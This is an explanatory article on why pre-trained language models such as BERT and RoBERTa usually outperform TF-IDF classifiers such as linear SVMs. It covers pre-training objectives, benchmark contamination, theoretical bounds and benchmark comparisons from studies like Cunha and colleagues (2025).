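# Pre-training corpora and the advantage of pre-trained language models over traditional text classifiers

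## Traditional and pre-trained text classifiers and how they differ

Text classification means assigning a text to one of a fixed list of categories, such as labeling an email as spam or not spam, a news story by topic, or a film review as positive or negative. Researchers usually use machine learning for this. They collect texts with known labels, train a classifier on some of them, and test it on the rest. A benchmark is a public dataset with a standard split into training and test examples.

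A traditional classifier trains only on labelled examples and usually represents each text by weighted counts of its words. A pre-trained classifier starts from a language model, a neural network already trained on a large body of unlabelled text (the pre-training corpus), and adapts that network to the labelled task. Pre-trained classifiers usually score higher. For instance, *Comparing BERT against traditional machine learning text classification* (González-Carvajal and Garrido-Merchán, 2020) used 50,000 film reviews from IMDb and reports that the pre-trained model BERT classified 93.9% of the held-out reviews correctly, compared with 89.9% for a linear support vector machine.

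The source of BERT's four-point lead matters to anyone who has to sort other text, such as reviews from another website or complaints to a bank, because it affects whether the lead will hold there. If BERT learned something general about English from its corpus, the lead should carry over. If the corpus happened to include the benchmark's test reviews, part of the lead may disappear on other text.

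### Classifiers built on word counts

The traditional method starts by counting words and ignoring their order. Software splits each training text into words, gives every distinct word its own column in a table, and records how often each word occurs in each text. According to *Feature extraction*, a documentation page for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, 10,000 short texts such as emails contain about 100,000 distinct words in total, but any one email uses only 100 to 1,000 of them, so nearly every cell in the table is zero.

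Raw counts give too much influence to words like "the". The standard correction comes from document search, where Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, argued that a match on a rare word should count for more than a match on a common one. In her scheme, for a collection of 200 documents, a word found in 90 of them had weight 2 and a word found in three had weight 7. The version in use today is TF-IDF, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency:

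tf × log(N/df)

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the text, N is the number of texts in the collection, and df is the number of texts that contain the word. Suppose that of 10,000 training reviews, 6,000 contain "film" and 100 contain "dreadful". With natural logarithms, "film" gets log(10,000/6,000), about 0.51, and "dreadful" gets log(10,000/100), about 4.61. A review that uses "film" three times and "dreadful" once has 1.53 in the "film" column and 4.61 in the "dreadful" column.

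Robertson, in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, justifies the logarithm by assuming that words occur independently of one another. The chance that a document contains two words is then the product of their separate chances, and logarithms turn that product into a sum of weights. He concedes that words don't occur independently, but the assumption still favours the logarithm over a plain fraction. The formula varies slightly between software packages. By default, scikit-learn adds 1 to both N and df, as if one extra document contained every word, and then adds 1 to the logarithm, so that a word found in every text keeps some weight. It also scales each row to length one, which keeps long reviews from outweighing short ones.

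The classifier itself is a weighted sum. Training attaches a weight w to every column, and for a new text with TF-IDF values x the classifier computes

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

and outputs "positive" if the score is above zero. Logistic regression picks the weights that make the correct training labels as probable as possible. A linear support vector machine picks the weights that leave the widest margin between the two classes.

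A linear rule does surprisingly well on text. In *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines* (1998), Joachims reported that a linear rule could separate every category in a collection of medical abstracts and many of the categories in a collection of Reuters news stories. He also found that hardly any words were useless. He ranked the 9,962 words of the Reuters training set by how informative they were, and a classifier that used only the lowest-ranked words still did much better than chance. This suggests a weakness in the method, because many of the words missing from a limited set of labelled examples presumably carry label information too.

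Word counts also lose information about the words they do cover. In scikit-learn's example, "This is the first document" and "Is this the first document?" produce identical rows. Adding columns for pairs of adjacent words recovers some of the order but makes the table much larger. Similarity of meaning is harder to recover. "Dreadful" and "awful" are separate columns, no more related than "dreadful" and "Tuesday", and the classifier can learn only from the labels that both words suggest the same class.

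### Word vectors

Learning from unlabelled text can avoid the similarity problem. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), a paper from Google, criticised the treatment of words as atomic units, which was common in systems of its day. Its method, word2vec, gives each word a vector (a list of numbers) and adjusts the numbers so that words and their neighbours predict one another. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Learning good vectors from 1.6 billion words took less than a day. A follow-up, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), used far more training text than earlier models and reported a great improvement, especially for rare names. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) produces vectors of the same general kind.

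A classifier can average the vectors of all the words in a review and apply a linear rule to the average. Such a classifier falls halfway between the traditional and pre-trained families. It benefits from unlabelled text, but each word has the same vector in every sentence, so "mouse" has one vector for both the animal and the computer device. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call such vectors static in *Masked Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook.

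The volume of training text alone does not explain why BERT is a better starting point than static word vectors such as GloVe. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, point out that GloVe was trained on roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT on only about 3 billion, yet GloVe did worse in their tests.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

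*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model that many later comparisons use to represent pre-trained classifiers. BERT first splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 words and word fragments, so an unfamiliar word becomes a string of familiar pieces. Each token starts with a vector that depends on the token and its position in the input. A transformer, the type of neural network that BERT uses, revises these vectors in twelve layers. In each layer, self-attention recomputes every token's vector as a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens in the passage, on both sides. By the last layer, "mouse" has a different vector in a sentence about cheese than in one about keyboards.

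The smaller of the two BERT models has 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, which pre-training sets through a fill-in-the-blank exercise. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of these with a blank marker and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. It doesn't blank them all because the texts the network will later classify contain no blanks. At each picked position, the network outputs a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and the training loss is the average of −log P(correct token) over these positions. If the correct token is "dull", a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 at that position, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss. Nobody has to label the text, because the original tokens are the correct answers.

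BERT was also trained on a second exercise, predicting whether two passages were adjacent in the source. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019), a retraining of BERT at Facebook, dropped this exercise and found that scores on later tasks held steady or rose slightly. The masked-word exercise is therefore the relevant one here, and "pre-training objective" will mean an exercise of this kind that needs only unlabelled text.

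Devlin and colleagues turn the network into a classifier by passing the final vector of a special token, which opens every input, to a new classification layer. This layer multiplies the 768-number vector by a table of weights with one row per class and converts the results into probabilities. For a two-class task, the table holds 1,536 weights, compared with the 110 million parameters that come from pre-training. Fine-tuning then adjusts all the new and pre-trained parameters together on the labelled examples, with three passes over them in one set of BERT experiments. According to Jurafsky and Martin, minimal changes to the pre-trained parameters, often confined to the last few layers, typically give reasonable performance.

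### A word missing from the labelled data

In a hypothetical set of 2,000 labelled film reviews, "dreadful" occurs in 40, nearly all of them negative, and "appalling" occurs in none. A test review reads, "The script is appalling."

The TF-IDF table has no column for "appalling". scikit-learn drops any word that was absent from the training texts, which leaves only "the script is", three words that good and bad reviews share. The score is therefore close to b, and the output is little better than a guess. A single occurrence of "appalling" in the training data might not have helped, since Joachims included only words that occurred at least three times.

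BERT's corpus of books and encyclopedia articles almost certainly contains the word "appalling". In a sentence such as "conditions in the camp were ___", the network lowers its loss by giving some probability to both "appalling" and "dreadful", which is easy if the two words have similar vectors. Fine-tuning on the labelled reviews then associates vectors near "dreadful" with the negative label. The vector for "appalling" is among them, so the classifier labels the new review containing that word negative, even though none of the labelled reviews contained it.

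This outcome is not guaranteed, because "superb" fits "the script is ___" as well as "appalling" does. The network can learn to separate praise from complaint only from passages where the surrounding words give a clue. Static vectors would also provide much of the benefit, so the example does not prove that a transformer is necessary.

### Four changes at once

An experimenter who replaces a support vector machine on TF-IDF with a fine-tuned BERT changes at least four things in one move.

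Pre-trained classifiers differ from traditional ones in architecture. A transformer can use word order and let "not" reverse the effect of "good", and it has that capacity even if its parameters start out random and it never trains on unlabelled text.

Pre-trained classifiers are also trained on a pre-training objective, filling in blanks in text. This may leave the parameters in a state that lets the model learn more from the labelled examples, and that could be true almost regardless of which text is used.

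The classifier also gains vocabulary, grammar and facts about the world from the corpus. For example, a network trained to fill blanks only in the 2,000 labelled reviews would never have processed the word "appalling", and would have to infer its meaning from its fragments.

Pre-training may also expose the classifier to the benchmark's own text. If a web page in the corpus contained the review of the appalling script, the network has already been trained on that sentence.

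A higher score on the benchmark could come from any mixture of the four. Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) point out in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* that two of them, very large corpora and the new pre-training objectives, arrived at about the same time, so rising scores don't show how much each contributed. Liu and colleagues made a related complaint about comparisons among pre-trained models, which differed in training time and tuning as well as in data, some of it private.

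The corpora are large enough to make both corpus explanations plausible. BERT trained on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, which Krishna and colleagues put at about 13 GB of plain text. (Liu and colleagues put the same material at 16 GB and suspect that the gap comes from how teams cleaned the Wikipedia text.) RoBERTa trained on just over 160 GB, which includes BERT's books and Wikipedia, 63 million news articles, web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and story-like pages from a general web crawl. By comparison, the ten classification benchmarks that Krishna and colleagues study each have between 27 MB and about 1.4 GB of training text.

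In DBPedia14, one of those ten, the task is to identify the topic of texts drawn from Wikipedia. BERT was also pre-trained on Wikipedia, so some overlap could arise without any carelessness. According to Liu and colleagues, BERT's training went through its corpus about 40 times, with words blanked out in ten different patterns.

Contamination is the presence of benchmark test examples in a model's training text. In input contamination, the test text appears without its label, as when a crawler collects the page where a review was first published. In input-and-label contamination, the text appears with its correct label, for example because someone posted a copy of the whole dataset online. The two can be hard to separate, since a page that prints one star next to a review effectively reveals the label. A network trained on both text and label could in principle memorise the answer, while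 one trained on the text alone could not, but might still benefit from having seen the exact wording. Only pre-trained models can benefit from contamination, because traditional classifiers train on no outside text.

### Measuring whether the lead carries over

The natural check is to test both classifiers on a new source, meaning text from a website, publisher, platform, field or period that did not supply the labelled training examples. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues train classifiers on short reviews by professional film critics and test them on full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. The transfer drop is a classifier's score on its original source minus its score on the new one. It can be negative if the new text is easier.

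A small transfer drop sounds like a recommendation, but it describes one classifier and leaves out the level from which that classifier fell. For a choice between two classifiers the more useful quantity is the share of the advantage kept. Write P for the pre-trained classifier's score and T for the traditional one's:

share kept = (P_new − T_new) / (P_old − T_old)

Suppose the pre-trained classifier scores 94 on the original source and 80 on the new one, while the traditional classifier scores 88 and 77. The pre-trained classifier loses more points, 14 against 11, but it is still ahead on the new source, though its lead has halved from six points to three. The table compares this invented case with two others that have the same starting scores.

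| Invented case | Pre-trained, old → new | Traditional, old → new | Transfer drops | Lead, old → new | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead halves | 94 → 80 | 88 → 77 | 14 and 11 | 6 → 3 | 0.5 |
| Lead grows | 94 → 86 | 88 → 74 | 8 and 14 | 6 → 12 | 2.0 |
| Lead reverses | 94 → 72 | 88 → 75 | 22 and 13 | 6 → −3 | −0.5 |

The new lead equals the old lead minus the difference between the drops, so the share kept is 1 − (drop of P − drop of T)/(old lead). In the first row that is 1 − 3/6. The traditional classifier overtakes only when the pre-trained one's extra loss exceeds its original lead, as in the third row, where the extra loss is nine points and the lead was six. The share is unreliable when the original lead is small. With an original lead of half a point, one point of noise in either drop changes the share by 2, so it is better to report the leads themselves.

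If contamination produced part of the network's original lead, that part should disappear on text the network has never processed, and the share of the lead it keeps should fall below 1. A share below 1 doesn't by itself show contamination, though. The share can also fall because the new source has unreliable labels, which pull every classifier's score towards chance, or because its vocabulary differs from that of both the labelled examples and the pre-training corpus. A high share doesn't rule out contamination either if the new source was itself in the corpus, which is a real possibility for a public website and a 160 GB corpus.

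## The argument that large corpora teach general representations

The usual explanation for the lead of pre-trained classifiers credits the corpus. The argument has three steps:

1. To fill in missing words across books, encyclopedia articles and web pages, a network has to track grammar, meaning and topic.
2. The vectors it computes along the way therefore hold most of what a classifier needs for sentiment, topic and many other tasks.
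3. The labelled examples only have to show which part of that information matters for the task at hand, and a few are enough.

If all this is right, a pre-trained classifier should stay ahead on other text as well as on the benchmark.

### Evidence from BERT, RoBERTa and probing

Devlin and colleagues describe earlier language models as learning "general language representations" and present BERT as a better way to learn them. Some of their results fit the argument well. In one experiment, they froze BERT and fed its vectors to a small separate network that picks out names in text. This network reached an F1 score of 96.1, compared with 96.4 for fine-tuned BERT, so the vectors already held nearly all the information the task required. In another, they fine-tuned networks of different sizes on only 3,600 labelled examples. Accuracy rose from 79.8% with the smallest network to 87.8% with the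 largest, which was also by far the best at predicting missing words.

RoBERTa provides weaker evidence for the importance of the corpus. When Liu and colleagues increased the text from 16 GB to 160 GB and kept the number of training steps the same, accuracy on a film-review benchmark rose from 95.3% to 95.6%. They took this as confirming the importance of data size and diversity, though they acknowledged in a footnote that the experiment can't separate the two. Training five times as long on the larger corpus added another 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 from the extra text.

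Other researchers have looked for linguistic knowledge inside BERT. They freeze the model and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from its vectors, such as whether a word is a noun. One such study is optimistically titled *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019). *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey, lists parts of speech, phrase boundaries and grammatical roles among the properties that probes can recover. It also cites evidence that BERT handles negation badly and barely reacts to malformed input. According to the review of earlier work in *BERTnesia* (2020), probes find basic patterns such as part of speech in the lower layers, but researchers disagree about where meaning is represented.

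A successful probe shows that the vectors contain a property, but not that the classifier uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained the networks on data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any decision, and then probed them for tense. For the simplest network, which adds up word vectors, the probe was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the same network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Chance was 50%.

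Much of the tense information came from the networks' initial GloVe vectors. When the vectors were random instead, the probe's accuracy on that simple network fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. This counts against treating a probe as an explanation of a classifier's success, but it supports the first step of the argument, because the unlabelled text evidently did supply grammatical information. The experiments used older networks, not transformers.

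*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests more directly whether BERT uses the information in its vectors. It removes a property from the vectors and measures how much worse BERT becomes at predicting words. Removing grammatical properties hurt word prediction more than removing random directions did. Word prediction therefore seems to draw on grammar, as the argument requires, but a fine-tuned sentiment classifier might still not use it.

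It is also unclear how general the representations learned from large corpora are. In *Analyzing Text Representations by Measuring Task Alignment*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez, Primadhanty and colleagues (2023) grouped texts by the similarity of their vectors and checked how well the groups matched the labels. The match explained how well classifiers performed. This suggests that the quality of a representation depends on the task, so one that separates news topics may not separate sincere complaints from sarcastic ones.

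### Classification as sentence completion

Probing does not explain why predicting words helps with classification. In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) give a precise answer for models that predict the next word, such as GPT-2.

Suppose someone could look up the true probability of every next word after any text. To classify a film review, they could compare the probabilities of ":)" and ":(" coming next. Most reviews continue with an ordinary word like "The", so it works better to append "This movie is" and compare the probabilities of "good", "boring" and similar adjectives. For news stories, they could append "This article is about". In each case, the classifier is a weighted sum of next-word probabilities, with positive weights on some words, negative weights on others and zero on the rest. It has the same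 form as the linear rule on TF-IDF, but its inputs are the probabilities of the next word instead of the words already in the text.

Saunshi and colleagues call a task natural if a weighted sum of this kind solves it well. More exactly, a task is (τ, B)-natural if some set of weights, none larger than B in absolute value, gets the classification loss down to τ using the true probabilities. Real models only approximate those probabilities. Let ε be the gap between the model's average prediction loss and the lowest loss that any model could achieve. Their theorem is then

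classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

The remaining symbol, γ, measures how well the pre-training text covers the task's text. It is the largest number, up to 1, for which every text's probability in the pre-training distribution is at least γ times its probability in the task distribution. If film reviews make up a thousandth of the corpus, γ for a film-review task may be only 0.001.

The proof takes three steps. First, small errors in the weighted sum can cause only small increases in classification loss, because the loss function has no sudden jumps. Second, the average squared error on the task's text is at most 1/γ times the average over all pre-training text. The worst case is a model that makes all its mistakes on film reviews. Third, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the squared error on each text to 2B² times the model's excess prediction loss on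 that text. Because this limit applies to the squared error, the final bound contains a square root, so cutting ε to a quarter only halves the second term.

Some invented numbers show how loose this bound is. Under the hinge loss, a common loss function, a classifier that always outputs zero has a loss of 1. A loss of zero requires a weighted sum of at least 1 in the right direction. If the telling adjectives favour the correct class by only 0.1 in total probability, the weights have to be about 10. With B = 10 and γ = 0.001, the second term falls to 0.1 only when ε is 0.00000005. No one knows ε for real English, but a gap that small is implausible. Saunshi and colleagues call the worst case pessimistic and prove a tighter bound for models whose errors are spread more evenly.

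The theorem is more useful as an account of what matters. They tested the central assumption directly by training linear classifiers on various outputs of a small GPT-2, without adjusting GPT-2 or adding prompts. The table gives percentage accuracy on film-review sentences with two classes and news stories with four.

| Input to the linear classifier | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's internal features (768 numbers) | 87.5 | 90.7 |
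| Average word vector, weighted by predicted probability (768 numbers) | 83.3 | 84.6 |
| Probabilities of up to 30 relevant words | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| Probabilities of one or two words per class | 78.7 | 75.4 |
| Random mixtures of all word probabilities (768 numbers) | 67.5 | 58.5 |

Thirty well-chosen probabilities are enough to classify text fairly well, and adding a prompt raised those two scores to 85.4% and 86.1%. This is good evidence that these tasks are at least roughly natural. But the internal features did better than the probabilities, and the theory doesn't fully explain why. Saunshi and colleagues can derive a guarantee for the internal features only by assuming a linear relation between them and the probability-weighted averages, and that relation holds only weakly in GPT-2. Fine-tuning the whole model did better still, at 91.4% and 94.5%, but the theorem doesn't cover fine-tuning.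 It also doesn't cover BERT, which fills in blanks instead of predicting the next word.

The theorem's bound improves as γ rises, that is, as the corpus comes to resemble the task's text, which is not quite the same as the corpus becoming more general. If the task includes text that could never occur in the pre-training distribution, the theorem gives no guarantee. A huge, varied corpus helps because it probably contains some text like the task's.

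The theorem also shows only that good weights exist, not how many labelled examples it takes to find them. Zhao, Chen and Du (2023) study that question in *Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training*. They treat each vocabulary word as a class in the pre-training task and use a number ν to measure how diverse these classes are in the network's last layer. The downstream classifier's excess error then shrinks like 1/(ν√n), where n is the number of pre-training examples, compared with 1/√m for ordinary training on m labelled examples. With a billion pre-training examples and 10,000 labelled ones, and ignoring constants, pre-training has the better rate as long as ν is above about 0.003.

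### Hidden states and prompts

Saunshi and colleagues assume that a linear rule on word probabilities can recover the label. Wei, Xie and Ma (2021), in *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, try to prove this from a model of how text arises. Their simplest version is a hidden Markov model, in which text comes from a sequence of unobserved states. Each state determines the probabilities of the next state and of the word that appears. The correct label depends on how probable each starting state is, given the text.

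In a simple example, a text has one of two hidden states, praise or complaint, which sets the probabilities of three words. Under praise, "superb" has probability 0.6, "dull" 0.1 and "film" 0.3. Under complaint, the probabilities of "superb" and "dull" are swapped. If a pre-trained model gives "superb" a probability of 0.5 in a blank, the probability q that the state is praise must satisfy 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.5, so q is 0.8. A linear formula therefore recovers the probability of each hidden state from the word probabilities.

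This works only if no state's word probabilities are a weighted combination of the other states' probabilities. If a third state, mixed feelings, produced "superb" and "dull" with probability 0.35 each, its predictions would be identical to those from an even chance of praise and complaint, so no formula could use them to distinguish the two situations. The condition also requires at least as many words as hidden states, which Wei and colleagues consider unrealistic for language.

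Prompt tuning relaxes the requirement that all hidden states have distinguishable word probabilities. The pre-trained network stays fixed, but training adjusts both the linear rule on top and an artificial word vector placed in front of the text. The artificial word can effectively rule out hidden states that don't matter for the task, so only the relevant states need distinguishable word probabilities, though there is a further technical condition on which states can follow which. In experiments on artificial text, prompt tuning still did well in cases where a linear rule alone did badly.

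This supports the middle step of the argument better because it explains where the useful information comes from, but it is further from practice. Wei and colleagues assume a model that predicts every word with exactly the right probability, and they leave out ordinary fine-tuning because it would require analyzing the network's internal weights.

### Prediction loss does not settle accuracy

A better word predictor does not necessarily make a better classifier, although both analyses could suggest that it does. Wu, Lee and Ge give two counterexamples in *Connecting Pre-trained Language Models and Downstream Tasks via Properties of Representations*. Both concern the raw scores that a network computes before converting them into probabilities. In the first, changing a word's probability from one in 100,000 to one in ten billion barely affects the prediction loss, but it changes the raw score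 greatly and can change the output of a classifier that relies on it. In the second, adding the same amount to every word's raw score leaves all the probabilities unchanged but makes the scores useless to a classifier with fixed thresholds. They restore a guarantee by having the classifier ignore very low scores and by assuming a particular structure in the network's vectors, for which they find some evidence in real models.

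In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) show that models with almost the same pre-training loss can differ in classification accuracy. They generated artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest possible prediction loss, 3.196 for one dataset. A normally trained transformer reached a loss of 3.204 and 89.9% accuracy on a classification task. The same architecture, trained with an extra objective designed to make it worse at classification, reached a loss of 3.206 but only 83.1% accuracy. On the same kind of text, larger networks were also 6.9 percentage points more accurate than smaller ones with the same loss.

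Liu, Xie and colleagues' most damaging result for the sentence-completion account comes from giving a linear classifier the true word probabilities, which by definition have the lowest possible loss. It scored 71.2%, while the ordinary transformer's internal features did almost 19 points better. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives an upper limit on loss only for natural tasks, but it suggests that training puts useful structure into the vectors beyond what accurate prediction requires. They attribute this to standard training tending to settle on solutions where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss.

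This evidence is limited because it comes from artificial text and near-perfect prediction, which real language models don't reach, but results on real text point the same way. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 variants of a model with one billion parameters and fine-tuned them on question answering and common-sense reasoning. When they compared the variants in pairs, the better next-word predictor did better after fine-tuning in only 33% to 38% of pairs, which is worse than chance. A measure based on filling in missing spans picked the better variant in 61% to 70% of pairs, so part of the failure probably comes from comparing models that were pre-trained on different tasks. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) tested two ways of augmenting the training text and found correlations of only 0.38 and 0.30 between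 improvements in prediction and improvements in task accuracy.

Prediction loss is a decent guide to how well models classify text as they grow, as in Devlin and colleagues' comparison of sizes, but a poor one among models of the same size. So a corpus that lowers the loss won't necessarily produce a better classifier, and a classifier may be better for other reasons.

### Error on a new source

None of this yet covers a classifier that trains on film reviews and then has to sort reviews of toasters. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound for that case:

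error on new source ≤ error on old source + d/2 + s + λ

The distance d measures how much the two sources differ for the type of classifier in use. Any two classifiers of that type disagree at some rate on each source, and d is twice the largest possible gap between those two rates. Researchers can approximate it without labels by training a classifier to tell the sources apart. The term s accounts for the error in estimating d from a limited sample. The term λ is the lowest error, summed over the two sources, that any single classifier of this type could achieve. If λ is large, no classifier of this type works well on both sources, so training on the old one can't be expected to produce a good classifier for the new one.

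Pre-training could reduce λ. "Unpredictable" is positive when it describes a plot and negative when it describes a toaster, but a linear rule on word counts must give it the same weight in both cases. BERT's vector for the word depends on its context, so one rule on those vectors might classify both uses correctly. However, vectors that distinguish plots from toasters may also make the two sources easier to tell apart, which would raise d, so the net effect has to be measured.

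The bound can't rank two classifiers. Subtracting the old error from both sides gives an upper limit on one classifier's transfer drop, but a smaller upper limit for BERT than for a support vector machine would not prove that BERT's actual drop is smaller. The limits are also very loose. For a linear rule on 768 features, with 100,000 unlabelled texts from each source and 95% confidence, s alone is about 1.7, even though an error rate can't exceed 1. Researchers can use the theory to decide what to look for when transfer fails, but it doesn't guarantee that a pre-trained classifier will keep its lead.

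### Four predictions

The general-representation argument does make claims that experiments can test.

If the argument is right, pre-training on a smaller or narrower corpus should lower performance on later tasks, because the network is trained on fewer examples of the words and constructions those tasks use. If pre-training on the task's own few megabytes of text worked nearly as well, the large corpus could hardly be the main cause of the advantage over traditional classifiers. Any comparison of corpora has to control for how closely each one resembles the task's text, because a narrow corpus on the right subject could beat a broad one.

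The lead of pre-trained models should be largest where labels are few. As the labelled set grows, a traditional classifier will have seen a word like "appalling" often enough to learn its weight, so pre-training will add less. Of the predictions, this one is the least useful for ruling out other explanations. Pre-training would also help most with few labels if it merely made the network easier to train, and contamination might have the same effect.

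If pre-trained models outperform traditional classifiers because they learn general representations, they should keep their lead when researchers remove the test text from the corpus and pre-train again. A few thousand test reviews are a tiny part of a corpus of billions of words, so deleting them should barely affect what the network learns about English. If the lead shrinks noticeably, some of it came from exposure to the test text.

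If large corpora teach general representations, pre-trained models should keep their lead over traditional classifiers on text from new sources. The share of the lead they keep should be close to 1 wherever the labels are reliable and the task is the same. Benchmarks that change the source of the test text can check this. The strictest check uses text written after the corpus was collected, since the model can't have trained on it.

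## Side-by-side comparisons on standard benchmarks

Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025), in *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*, compared twelve classifiers on 22 datasets, enough to show how far pre-trained classifiers lead and how much that lead varies. Three are traditional classifiers on TF-IDF counts: a linear support vector machine (SVM), logistic regression, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Four are pre-trained models of moderate size, including BERT and RoBERTa. The other five are large language models, mostly with seven or eight billion parameters, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. Cunha and colleagues fine-tuned all nine pre-trained models on the labelled examples.

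They divided most of the datasets into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the others. To save time, they divided the three largest datasets into five parts instead. The scores are macro-F1. F1 combines precision (of the texts given a label, the share that should have it) with recall (of the texts that should have the label, the share that were given it). Macro-F1 averages F1 over the classes with equal weight, so a classifier can't score well by ignoring rare classes.

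Cunha and colleagues did the most tuning on the models that need the least compute. They tried ten values of the SVM's main setting, which controls how heavily training penalises mistakes. For BERT and its relatives, they fixed the learning rate and tried two text lengths and two batch sizes. They tried only one configuration of each large model. Careless tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the SVM's deficits.

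| Dataset | Task | Words per text | Linear SVM | RoBERTa | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Film-review sentences, 2 classes | 19 | 78.9 | 93.2 | 96.5 |
| TREC | Questions, 6 types | 10 | 68.8 | 95.5 | 96.1 |
| AG News | News, 4 topics | 37 | 91.8 | 94.2 | 95.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Forum posts, 20 groups | 96 | 89.8 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| WOS-5736 | Scientific papers, 11 fields | 201 | 91.2 | 90.5 | 91.9 |

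Across all 22 datasets, RoBERTa leads the SVM by 8.0 points on average, and Llama 3.1 leads it by 11.3. (Cunha and colleagues put the average lead of large models over traditional ones at about 7%, which is hard to square with their own scores.)

The extra points take much longer to compute. On a dataset of 38,000 computer science papers, the SVM took two minutes per round to train and test, RoBERTa took 39 minutes, and Llama 3.1 took nearly five hours. On average, the large models took 590 times as long as the traditional ones.

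### Where the lead is large

Nine of the 22 datasets have texts that average fewer than 30 words. RoBERTa's lead over the SVM averages 14.6 points on those nine and 3.4 points on the other thirteen. Five of the nine consist of film-review sentences, so they are hardly independent evidence, but the average lead on the other four is almost the same, at 15.1 points.

Most of the short datasets are about sentiment and most of the long ones are about topic, so the effects of length and task are hard to separate. Two sets of Yelp reviews help a little, because both are long and about sentiment. On the smaller set, RoBERTa leads the SVM by only 3.1 points, but the SVM already scores 94.8. RoBERTa closes 60% of the remaining distance to a perfect score, compared with 68% on SST2 and 29% on AG News, which suggests that the task matters as well as the length. On the larger Yelp set, which has six classes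 instead of two, RoBERTa closes just 18%.

WebKB and Reuters90 are exceptions to the pattern. On WebKB, a collection of university web pages averaging 209 words, RoBERTa leads the SVM by 12.3 points. On Reuters90, a news collection with 90 classes of very unequal size, it leads the SVM by 8.7 points. Almost all of that gap comes from the choice of traditional classifier, since logistic regression scores 41.5 against RoBERTa's 41.9.

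The 27-point gap on TREC should also be interpreted with some caution. Words such as "who" and "where" are good clues to a question's type, but many TF-IDF pipelines discard them as too common to be useful. Cunha and colleagues do not state in the paper whether theirs did.

### Two early studies that disagree

Earlier and smaller comparisons reached opposite conclusions. González-Carvajal and Garrido-Merchán recommended BERT as the default after it won on all four of their datasets. It won by 4.9 points on tweets about disasters, 6.1 on Portuguese news and 19.8 on Chinese hotel reviews; the fourth dataset was IMDb film reviews. In *A Comparison of SVM against Pre-trained Language Models (PLMs) for Text Classification*, Wahba, Madhavji and Steinbacher (2022) found that pre-trained models gave no significant gain over a linear SVM, and they recommended the SVM.

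Their choice of data explains much of this. González-Carvajal and Garrido-Merchán used two datasets of reviews, one of tweets, and one of news. Wahba and colleagues used four topic-like tasks: BBC news, 20 Newsgroups, consumer complaints about financial products, and support tickets from an IT company. Cunha and colleagues later found large gaps on most of the kinds of text in the first study and small gaps on most of those in the second.

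The baselines differed too. Wahba and colleagues trained their SVM on single words, word pairs and word triples. González-Carvajal and Garrido-Merchán used a linear SVM only on IMDb. For the other datasets they used software that selects a model automatically, and for the Portuguese and Chinese texts it selected gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees. Boosted trees tend to do badly on TF-IDF counts. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?*, a 2022 review by Scherp, Diera and colleagues, a boosted-tree model scores below a plain SVM on all five single-label benchmarks, by as much as twelve points on film reviews.

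The Chinese result is probably the least informative. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, and González-Carvajal and Garrido-Merchán don't describe separating them. With its default settings, the scikit-learn tool they used would treat everything between two punctuation marks as one "word", and few of these would recur. A score of 74.0% obtained this way is weak evidence of how BERT compares with a properly built Chinese baseline.

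Wahba and colleagues' conclusion has its own weaknesses. On a test set of about 114,000 consumer complaints, BERT scored 0.85 and the SVM 0.82. A three-point difference on that many texts is not due to chance, though its practical value is debatable. They also trained every pre-trained model for three passes at a single low learning rate. Their explanation for the tie on IT tickets, that a general corpus doesn't help with technical jargon, is plausible but untested. They note that BERT's tokenizer breaks "Kubernetes" into four meaningless fragments.

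Disputes over classifier comparisons are older than BERT. In *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization*, Sebastiani (2002) warned that differences in preprocessing, parameter choices and even scientific practice could influence published comparisons.

### The case for always running a linear baseline

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Linear Classifier* that anyone who fine-tunes a pre-trained model should also run a linear one, because it may be good enough and can expose mistakes. Their example is six legal benchmarks for which other researchers had published scores. A linear SVM scored within about a point of BERT on three of them and about ten points higher on US Supreme Court opinions (F1 of 78.2 against 68.3). BERT was clearly ahead only on the two datasets of European Court of Human Rights cases.

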